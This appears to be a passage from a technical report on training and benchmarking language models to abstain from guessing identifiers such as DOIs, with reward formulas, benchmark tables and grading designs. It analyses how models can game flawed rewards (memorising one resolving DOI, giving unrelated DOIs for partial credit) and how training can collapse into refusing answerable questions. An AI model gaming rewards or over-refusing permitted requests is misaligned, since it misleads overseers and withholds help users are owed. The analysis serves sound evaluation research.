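A developer can raise the confidence threshold for answering by rewarding abstention. If an abstention earns *a* points and *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering has the higher expected score only when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *a*, so the threshold is (1 + *a*)/2. To set a threshold *t*, the developer makes the abstention reward 2*t* − 1, a scheme that *TIAR* (2026) attributes to Wu and colleagues. For a 90% threshold, the reward is 0.8 points, nearly as much as the 1 point for a right answer.

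Wei and colleagues tried three abstention rewards on Llama 3.1 8B, this time with retrieved documents. The last two columns give the total score per 100 questions.

| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 31 | −184 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 | −118 |
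| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 35 | −92 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their measure scores a wrong answer as −1. If the penalty for an error is more than about 1.7 points, the model that earned 0.5 for abstaining does better. With a penalty of nine points, all three models would score higher by refusing every question.

*CalibraRL* (2026) adjusts the abstention reward to each question. Abstaining earns points if the model's other answers to that question suggest its accuracy is below a chosen threshold, and loses points if they suggest it is above. This reduces the reward for refusing easy requests.

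### Why a larger penalty may not work

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action* that one alternative, deducting nine points for each wrong answer in training, can fail in two ways.

A common step in reinforcement learning, which TruthRL also uses, can cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. The step takes the difference between each reply's reward and the group average, then divides it by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose a model writes eight replies, seven abstentions and one wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answer's adjusted score is −2.65. With a penalty of 9, the difference and the spread both become nine times as large, so the adjusted score is still −2.65. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Once a model rarely answers, it therefore learns as if the penalty were 1, and the confidence threshold for answering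 falls back to 50%.

The model can also learn to refuse everything if answering every question would lose points on average, because learning to decline questions it can't answer also makes it more likely to decline those it can. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training looks successful even as the model stops answering. In Che and colleagues' experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

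Requests for DOIs would easily meet this condition. With a penalty of 9, a model loses points by answering everything unless it gets more than 90% of the DOIs right. But collapse isn't certain, because Che and colleagues' proof covers only simplified models. The Llama model in TruthRL kept nearly all its right answers even though it started with more wrong answers than right ones.

A developer could also state the threshold in the prompt and vary it during training, so that one model could serve both a reading list and a court filing. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this with thresholds drawn at random between 0 and 1, but the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a training method meant to fix this.

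Telling a model the scoring rules without any training doesn't work well either. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered factual questions after reading how many points each outcome would earn, with 1 point for a right answer. When the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 100, about 42% of its answers were still wrong. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 points to 40, that share fell to 28.5%, but the model still answered some questions even though abstaining always earned more.

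### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of teaching a model when to refuse, a developer can teach it to state its confidence and let software decide. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

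where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64.

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, and any other confidence lowers the reward. The highest reward for a given answer is therefore *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

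If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer earns on average the square of its chance of being right, which is never less than the 0 points for an abstention. A DOI with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01, and a hopeless guess earns almost 0 if the model states a confidence near zero. RLCR therefore trains the model to state its confidence honestly but doesn't train it to refuse. A developer has to add software that withholds any identifier whose stated confidence is below a threshold. The developer can set that threshold at 50% for a reading list and 99% for a court filing without retraining the model. Che and colleagues recommend the same arrangement, because a model that always states its confidence can't end up refusing everything.

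Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, and they sometimes removed the information needed to answer it. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, then repeated the measurements on six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: right | Other sets: calibration error |
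|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other datasets, the calibration error still averaged 21 percentage points, which is far too large to rely on a 90% confidence threshold. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Even on HotpotQA, the AUC for this was only 0.69.

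The reward also barely distinguishes high confidence from very high confidence. If a model has a 90% chance of being right but states 99%, it loses only 0.0081 points on average. If the threshold for court filings were 99%, that exaggeration would let through identifiers with a 10% chance of being wrong.

A logarithmic penalty would be harsher on such overconfidence, but Damani and colleagues show that it can reward deliberate errors. If the model has a 30% chance of being right and honestly reports 30% confidence, its answer would earn about −0.31 points on average. The model would do better by writing an obviously false DOI with zero confidence, which earns 0. RLCR avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

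### Learning when to search

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use tools. While writing a reply, the model may call a search tool, and the software inserts the results. Training then scores the final answer and may deduct a cost for each search. If the model would be right with probability *p* from memory and *q* after a search that costs *c*, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, searching earns more when

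$$c < (1+L)(q-p)$$

Writing the rule for when a lookup is worthwhile as a reward shows how a developer can accidentally train a model to search too little. Suppose a correct DOI earns 1 point, and a search raises the chance of a correct one from 90% to 99% but deducts 0.1 points. If wrong answers lose nothing, searching adds an average of 0.09 points, which is less than the deduction, so the model learns to skip it. If wrong answers lose 9 points, searching adds an average of 0.9 points, well above the deduction.

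Models may also search too little because refusing is easier. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal" and counters it by rewarding refusals less when the model can probably answer the question, and even less when the model refuses too often overall.

If training doesn't penalize searches, models tend to search too much. When *Search-G1* (2026) removed the penalty, its models searched more and gave fewer exactly right answers. The training questions also affect how often models search. In *MMSearch-R1* (2025), a model searched more after training on a set with relatively few questions that it could answer without searching.

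Existing models are poor at judging by themselves whether help is worth a penalty. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let seven models consult an expert in exchange for a score penalty. At a penalty of 0.8 points, never asking would have given the highest score, but the seven models asked on 20.3% to 96.2% of questions. Six of them asked slightly more often at the largest penalty than when waiting for the expert carried no penalty.

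An unnecessary DOI lookup wastes little. A greater danger is that access to search makes a model less likely to say that it found nothing. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average, but reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Someone who asks for the DOI of an article that doesn't exist could receive the DOI of the nearest match. Training should therefore include requests for invented articles, where the right response is to search and then decline.

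A model's attempt to search can also indicate that it is unsure. According to *KARL* (2026), a method called MASH trains a model to search when it is unsure, then treats each attempted search as an abstention when no search tool is available. This would suit an assistant that must work both online and offline. *KARL* adds that models trained with methods of this kind still refuse too many questions they could have answered.

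### Using a resolver as the reward

Reinforcement learning requires scoring thousands of answers, which is expensive if people have to check them. A resolver can check DOIs automatically, but the reward must depend on whether the DOI belongs to the article in the request.

Suppose a developer gives 1 point for any DOI that resolves. A model could then memorise 10.1038/s41586-026-10549-w, the DOI of the *Nature* article on hallucination, and give it in reply to every request. It would earn full marks and be wrong nearly every time. A better procedure has three steps:

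1. Fetch the record for the DOI that the model gave.
2. Compare the record's title, first author, year and journal with those of the article in the request.
3. Give 1 point if they match, deduct the error penalty if they don't, and give 0 for an abstention.

The reward has to compare the DOI's record with the title in the user's request, not with a title the model writes beside the DOI. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by accurately citing a different article. If the user asks for suggestions without naming an article, the reward also needs a judgement of whether the work is relevant, because otherwise the model could earn it every time by citing the same famous paper.

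Partial credit can again reward a model for giving a wrong identifier. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, rewards both the share of citations that point to a stored source and how well the sources support the claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 60% of its citation reward for support and 40% for correct form. If a developer divided a DOI reward this way, a real but unrelated DOI would earn 0.4 points and an abstention would earn 0, so the model would learn to give an unrelated DOI instead of abstaining.

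The reward used in *ATTRICITE* (2026) comes closest to the stricter one. Choi, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a passage from a computer science paper with one citation removed, and let it search the Semantic Scholar database for the missing work. The model earned 1 point if the paper it selected matched the record of the original citation, and 0 otherwise. It had to choose from its search results, so it couldn't invent a paper.

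Training on only 350 passages raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on passages from later papers. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of the test passages, up from 58.6%, and when it appeared, the model chose it slightly more often than before. Accuracy also rose on biomedical passages, from 42.9% to 54.1%, although the training had included none. But a wrong choice and a failure to choose both earned 0, so declining never scored better than guessing. A developer who wanted the model to decline would have to add a penalty for wrong choices.

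A register can also score answers wrongly. When Naboulsi compared automatic database checks of citations with labels assigned by hand, the two agreed on only 46% of the sample. The databases had gaps, so the automatic checks couldn't distinguish a real work missing from the databases from an invented one. They also couldn't determine whether a real work supported the claim. Zhao, Tang and Qian reduced the problem of gaps by searching for each title in two databases as well as checking the DOI. That is a sensible way to check whether a work exists, but a reward for correct DOIs shouldn't count title matches, because a title search can succeed when the DOI is wrong. The score should also exclude requests that fail because a server is busy.

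Rewards can train a model to choose when to answer, search or decline, but even a perfect reward couldn't teach it DOIs that it never learned. If the model has to guess five random digits and writes eight replies, the chance that any of them is right is about one in 12,500, so training would almost never have a right answer to reinforce.

Other identifiers are harder to score. To check a statute number, software would have to compare the text of the provision with the request. A reference database can supply the correct birthday for a famous person. For most email addresses, the developer would need a private directory or a fixed rule.

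Training could also reward an abstention more when it helps the user. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what information was missing, and rewarded it only when the explanation matched a reference. For a DOI request, a similar reward could depend on whether the model named the right register and gave search terms that find the article.

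### Whether abstention carries over

A model may learn to abstain in one stage of training and stop abstaining after another. Many recent models go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, which often rewards only correct answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects for which developers had trained the models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models and also attributed the reduction to reasoning training.

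Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that reinforcement finetuning could reduce refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones restored much of the models' tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on answerable problems. The models may still have been able to recognise unanswerable questions after the original training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models show internal signs of recognising an unsolvable problem but fail to say so.

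How far this evidence applies to identifiers is uncertain. A model can discover by careful reading that a mathematics problem is unanswerable because a necessary number is missing. A request for an obscure article's DOI is complete and has a right answer, so to decline it the model has to recognise a gap in its own memory. Practice on faulty mathematics problems may not teach that.

After TruthRL's training on CRAG, Llama 3.1 8B also made fewer errors on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Without retrieved documents, its wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its right answers stayed at about 44%. It didn't become too cautious in mathematics, where it declined 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%. The supervised method did far worse on the same problems, so reinforcement learning transferred better to new tasks in this comparison. R-Tuning's results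 on unfamiliar subjects were mixed. On one set of questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than ordinary fine-tuning in the 13-billion-parameter model, but worse in the 7-billion-parameter one.

None of these studies trained a model to decline to produce DOIs, web addresses, email addresses or statute numbers from memory, or tested whether training on one of these types helps with another. Chen and colleagues' probes give some reason to doubt that it would, since they were of little use on any field of a reference except the one they were trained on. If a model's internal uncertainty signal is equally specific, a model trained to decline unknown DOIs may still guess section numbers.

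## How an identifier policy can be tested

To compare declining, lookup, a confidence threshold and warnings, a developer has to send the same requests to an assistant under each policy and score the replies by the same rules. The best-known benchmarks for abstention consist of general questions, so the developer would have to build most of this test.

### Choosing the requests

For each type of identifier, the test needs targets that are well known, obscure, newer than the model's training data, and non-existent.

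| Identifier | Well known | Obscure | Newer than the training data | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | A heavily cited article | An article with few citations | An article from last month | A plausible title that nobody has published |
| Web address | A large bank's login page | A report deep in a council's website | A page created last month | The login page of an invented bank |
| Email address | A university's press office | The secretary of a small society | An office that opened last month | An office that the organisation doesn't have |
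| Statute number | The fair use section of US copyright law | A rarely cited licensing rule | A provision enacted last month | An act that no legislature has passed |
| Date | Albert Einstein's birthday | A birthday that appears only in an obituary | The date of a recent court ruling | The date of a treaty that nobody signed |

A test should include well-known identifiers to detect over-refusal and obscure ones to detect guessing. When the identifiers are DOIs, the famous and obscure articles should come from the same journal and year, so that a model can predict the same part of each DOI. The main remaining difference is how often each string appears in training text, as with OpenAI's two MD5 hashes.

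Without tools, a model can get a new identifier right only by luck or by applying a rule. The tester should therefore separately score requests that a rule can answer, such as those that include a paper's arXiv identifier. The test should also include identifiers that have changed, such as the section number of the Voting Rights Act.

The tester should also search for each invented title before every run. The title may match a real article, and some invented references have acquired entries in Google Scholar.

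The test should use only email addresses that their owners publish for public contact. Private addresses and phone numbers need a separate test, in which declining is the right reply.

A published test can lose its value if models train on it. According to Epoch AI's results page for *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 factual questions, Qwen3-Max-Instruct may have seen the questions in training. But on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, 86 models scored almost the same on public questions as on private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. With DOIs, a tester can avoid the problem by drawing new articles from a register for each run.

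### Varying the conditions

Each request should appear in eight versions, covering every combination of tools on or off, stakes stated or unstated, and free text or a fixed format. With 50 targets in each of the 20 groups in the table, the test has 1,000 targets and 8,000 replies.

The test measures recall and abstention when tools are off, and whether the assistant searches and copies the result correctly when they are on. Testers should make some searches fail, for example by timing out, to see whether the assistant falls back on memory, which would break the provenance rule when nobody is likely to notice.

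The tester can tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer, such as nine points off, or what the identifier is for, such as a court filing. Stating a penalty tests whether the model can follow a scoring rule, while stating a purpose also tests whether it can judge how much harm an error would do, which is closer to what users require of it.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect how often an assistant declines to answer more than the choice of model does. When Epoch AI asked plain questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction that starts "This is a guessing game, not a test." Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a careful system prompt can also make models abstain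 more often. Developers should therefore test an assistant with the system prompt it will have when deployed.

The fixed format should be tested in two versions, one that requires a DOI and one that lets the field stay empty. If the model invents DOIs only when the field is required, the developer can fix the problem by making it optional. If the model also invents them when the field is optional, the requirement isn't the cause.

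### Grading a reply

A grader first checks whether the identifier resolves and then whether its record matches the request. If the request is for the DOI of the *Nature* article on hallucination, for example, the record should be for that article. The grader also has to check whether the assistant was truthful about where the identifier came from, and whether a refusal helped.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
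| The right DOI, described as coming from memory | Right, true provenance |
| The right DOI, described as checked in Crossref, when the log contains no search | Right, false provenance |
| The DOI of another *Nature* article | Substitution |
| A DOI that doesn't exist | Fabrication |
| No DOI, with advice to search Crossref for the title | Useful refusal |
| No DOI, with a claim that the article doesn't exist | Harmful refusal |

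The DOI has to match exactly, except for capitalization. A similarity score like the one Naser used for references is suitable only for comparing the record's title with the title in the request. If an article has both a preprint and a journal version, the request should specify one, or the grader should accept both DOIs.

Other identifiers take more work to check. The grader has to open a web address and compare the page with the one requested. A test message to an email address shows only that the address accepts mail, so the grader needs the organisation's own contact page to confirm who the address belongs to.

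Software can check an assistant's claims about where an identifier came from against the log of its tool calls. This check can't settle every case, because a famous DOI may be both in the search results and in the model's memory. A tester can find out which source the assistant used by changing one digit of the DOI in a simulated register. If the assistant gives the altered DOI, it copied the record, whereas the original DOI shows that it relied on memory despite having the record. An assistant that points out the discrepancy deserves credit, so a person should read those replies.

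A refusal is useful if the user can act on it. The grader can run the suggested search in the suggested register and check whether the article is among the first few results. If the article doesn't exist, the assistant should report that the search found no match and should not present a similar article as the one requested.

Warnings need a comparison instead of a single grade: the identifiers with warnings should be wrong more often than those without.

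### Two models and 100 requests

Suppose two models receive the same 100 requests. Model A answers all of them and gets 44 right. Model B answers 44, getting 39 right, and declines the other 56. Each model's score is its number of right answers minus *L* times its number of wrong ones, where *L* is the error penalty.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *L* = 0 | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 9 |
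|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 44 | 56 | 0 | 44 | −12 | −460 |
| Model B | 39 | 5 | 56 | 39 | 34 | −6 |
| Declining everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A has higher accuracy, which is the score at *L* = 0. But it gives only five more right answers than Model B and 51 more wrong ones, so Model B scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a tenth of a point.

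Coverage and selective accuracy explain the rest of the table. Model A has 100% coverage and 44% selective accuracy. Model B has 44% coverage and 88.6% selective accuracy (39 correct out of 44). A penalty of 9 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%. Model B's selective accuracy is just below that, so declining every question scores higher than Model B does.

Model B could do better without declining everything. If it also declined its ten least certain answers, and seven of those were right and three wrong, it would have 32 right answers and two wrong ones left. Its score at *L* = 9 would rise from −6 to 14.

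How many of Model B's 56 refusals were over-refusals depends on what it would have answered, which the table doesn't show. A tester can find out by sending the same requests again with an instruction to guess. Suppose Model B's answers then match Model A's, including the 39 that Model B had already got right. In that case, 51 of its refusals prevented an error and five withheld a right identifier, out of the 44 it could have given (11%).

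A test of an identifier policy should measure both coverage and selective accuracy. A model that correctly answers one easy request and declines the other 99 has a selective accuracy of 100% but a coverage of 1%.

A hundred requests are also too few to settle a close case. With 39 right answers out of 44, the 95% confidence interval for Model B's selective accuracy runs from about 76% to 95%. If the measured rate stayed at 88.6%, a tester would need roughly 2,000 answers to establish that the true accuracy is below 90%. At Model B's coverage, that would take more than 4,500 requests.

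### When the grader is wrong

When the penalty is high, a single grading error can reverse the result. If one of the five Model B answers marked wrong was right, Model B has 40 right and four wrong, and its score at *L* = 9 is 4 instead of −6. Each right answer that a grader marks wrong lowers the score by 1 + *L* points.

Gaps in registers cause many such errors. Suppose a share *r* of a model's references are real, and a register lists a share *c* of real works and no invented ones. Among the references that the grader can't find, the share that are real is

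$$\frac{r(1-c)}{r(1-c) + (1-r)}$$

If a register lists 95% of real works and half of a model's references are real, only about 5% of the references missing from the register are real. If 95% of the model's references are real, about 49% of the missing ones are real. A grader that treats "not found" as "invented" may therefore work well for a weak model but be wrong about half of the references it flags for a good one.

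A tester can close much of this gap for DOIs by querying the general DOI resolver, which covers every registration agency, instead of Crossref alone. The grader needs a separate label for identifiers it still can't confirm or rule out. The tester can then calculate the score twice, counting these identifiers first as wrong and then as right. If two of Model B's five errors had this label, its score at *L* = 9 would lie between −6 and 14, and someone would have to check both identifiers by hand before choosing a policy.

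Answer keys contain mistakes too. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report noisy and incorrect labels in OpenAI's SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and cut the set to the 1,000 questions that Epoch AI also uses.

Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader. Kirichenko and colleagues used one to recognise abstentions, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. At that rate, it would misread about 12 replies in a test of 100. Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Ordinary software can compare two DOIs without this risk, so a tester needs a language model only to interpret the words around them.

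Some graders don't verify identifiers. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work run by Artificial Analysis, the grading model must judge citations by whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". It is given only the finished work, so it can't open the sources, and an invented DOI in the right format could pass. Artificial Analysis also has its own version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. This version gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, but it checks only against the case documents that the model received and doesn't check citations to case law and statutes.

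### How accuracy rewards guessing

A benchmark that doesn't deduct points for errors rewards even a wild guess. OpenAI points out that over thousands of test questions, a model that guesses unknown birthdays will score higher than one that admits it doesn't know them.

In SimpleQA results that OpenAI published for two of its models in September 2025, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model had slightly higher accuracy but made nearly three times as many errors. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Both scores are lower than the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

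For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a version in which they told the models that only right answers counted and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
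| GPT-5 mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the instruction to guess, GPT-5 mini was more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from abstaining rather than from weaker recall.

The same figures give an estimate of over-refusal. The instruction made GPT-5 mini answer about 62 more questions in every 100, which added only about six right answers and 56 errors. Roughly nine in ten of its refusals had therefore prevented an error, but the six right answers it had withheld were more than a quarter of all those it could give.

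A new version of a model can gain accuracy just by answering more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions without access to tools, and gives more right and more wrong answers. Its score is slightly lower when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that scoring still usually ignored errors. Only WildBench, which grades replies to real users, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. Its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help solve the problem and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

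Adding a calibration score doesn't solve the problem. A model that always gives a wrong DOI and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues make this point about calibration scores in general. Users would still receive wrong DOIs, and some would ignore the stated confidence.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model a benchmark's scoring rules before it answers, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

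A February 2026 test of the idea used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The penalties for a wrong answer were 0, 1, 3 and 9, which the prompts expressed as credit for abstaining. At a penalty of 3, an abstention earned 75% of the credit for a right answer, so a model should answer only if it was more than 75% sure.

They also tested whether each scoring method would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. Abstaining has no benefit when the stated penalty is 0, so in that case the model chose the better of its two answers. The table gives scores per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it.

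| Model | No penalty, scoring unstated | No penalty, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring because it withheld some right answers, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check raised every model's score at every penalty.

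Stating the penalty also helped without the check. When Kalai and colleagues deducted a point per error without telling the models, Grok 4 scored 2 and GPT-5 scored 5. When they stated the penalty in the prompt, the scores rose to 22 and 18. Claude Opus 4.5 also adjusted in the other direction, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was prompted to guess.

The models didn't adjust enough for high penalties, even though the prompt told them when to abstain. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had refused every question. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. For court filings, the result is evidence against a policy that simply tells a model to answer only when it is 90% sure.

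Some of the shortfall may come from errors in SimpleQA's answer key. If the key were wrong on three questions in every 100, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 70 at a penalty of 9. These errors probably don't explain all of the shortfall, because even at a penalty of 1, where they matter much less, none of the models scored above 46 without the check.

The experiment also differs from an identifier test. Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the scores don't rank the four models fairly. They scored only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which leaves out warnings. The questions were about general facts, and the researchers acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model could therefore do well when penalties are stated and still fail to recognise that a draft motion calls for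 caution.

### What existing benchmarks measure

AA-Omniscience comes closest to measuring both recall and abstention. It has 3,000 questions on business, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, health, law and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a fixed penalty of 1. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models scored only slightly above 0. On the current version, from October 2026, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the higher scores reflect real progress.

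Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score implies that it got about 22% of questions wrong. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, which with its net score implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The two models resemble Models A and B. At a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about −130 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 18. These comparisons are rough, because both models might decline more often if told that errors carried such a heavy penalty.

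The hallucination rate can mislead on its own, because a model can reach a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however little it knows. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.1 answered one more question in 100 correctly instead of declining it, its rate would go from 22 out of 32 to 22 out of 31, or from about 69% to 71%. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. The two changes would roughly cancel, so the extra right answer would barely change Claude Fable 5.1's score on the index.

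*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's ranking depended on how testers treated the questions it refused for safety reasons. It ranked at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered those questions in its place, and much lower when testers counted the refusals as failures. An identifier test should count safety refusals separately from abstentions due to uncertainty, because withholding a private phone number isn't over-refusal.

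AA-Omniscience reports results by subject rather than by type of answer, so a developer can't tell how well a model does on section numbers or dates. It also tests models without tools. It grades partly correct answers separately from wrong ones, which is reasonable for explanations but not for DOIs, where any error makes the answer wrong.

SimpleQA Verified does contain one type of exact identifier, since Epoch AI classes 22% of its answers as dates. The others are mostly people, numbers and places. Google, which created the set, combines accuracy and selective accuracy into a single score, their harmonic mean. If *r* is the share of all questions that a model gets right and *v* is its coverage, this score is

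$$F = \frac{2r}{1+v}$$

Model A would score 0.44 and Model B 0.54, so the formula rewards Model B's caution. But answering one more question raises a model's score whenever its chance of being right is above *F*/2. That threshold is 27% for Model B and can't exceed 50% for any model. The score is therefore better suited to a reading list than to a court filing, where a wrong identifier does more harm.

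Epoch AI instead reports plain accuracy. It now tells models to guess and has withdrawn the scores from before that change. The new scores make it easier to compare models' knowledge, but they contain almost no information about abstention. Every question in the set has an answer, so neither version tests how a model handles a request for something that doesn't exist.

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted them into six situations, two of which are close to an identifier test. "Stale" questions have answers that changed after the model's training, and "false premise" questions assume something untrue, as a request for the DOI of an invented article does. The main measure is recall, which here means how often the model abstains when it should.

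*AbstentionBench* reports results for models such as GPT-4o and o1, which are now old. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, has more recent figures for two of the 20 datasets in tables dated May 2026. The first column comes from its *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* and the second from its *Abstention on AbstentionBench QAQA*.

| Model | Abstained when the answer had changed | Abstained when the premise was false |
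|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 19.6% | 66.7% |

The large differences in the first column suggest that models vary a lot in how they treat facts that may be out of date. Gemini 3 seldom abstained on those questions, but every abstention was appropriate, while 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstentions were unnecessary. The differences in the second column are too small to rank the models, because the percentages are consistent with a set of only about 54 such questions. All three models now have successors.

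AbstentionBench also counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats. A DOI given with a warning could therefore count as an abstention, just as a refusal to give one would, but an identifier test has to compare these two policies.

Another mismatch is that the benchmark gives each question a single label for whether abstaining is right and applies it to every model. Whether a model without tools should give an obscure article's DOI depends on whether that model has learned it. The tester therefore has to find out what each model can recall, for example by asking it to guess, before deciding which of its refusals were mistakes.
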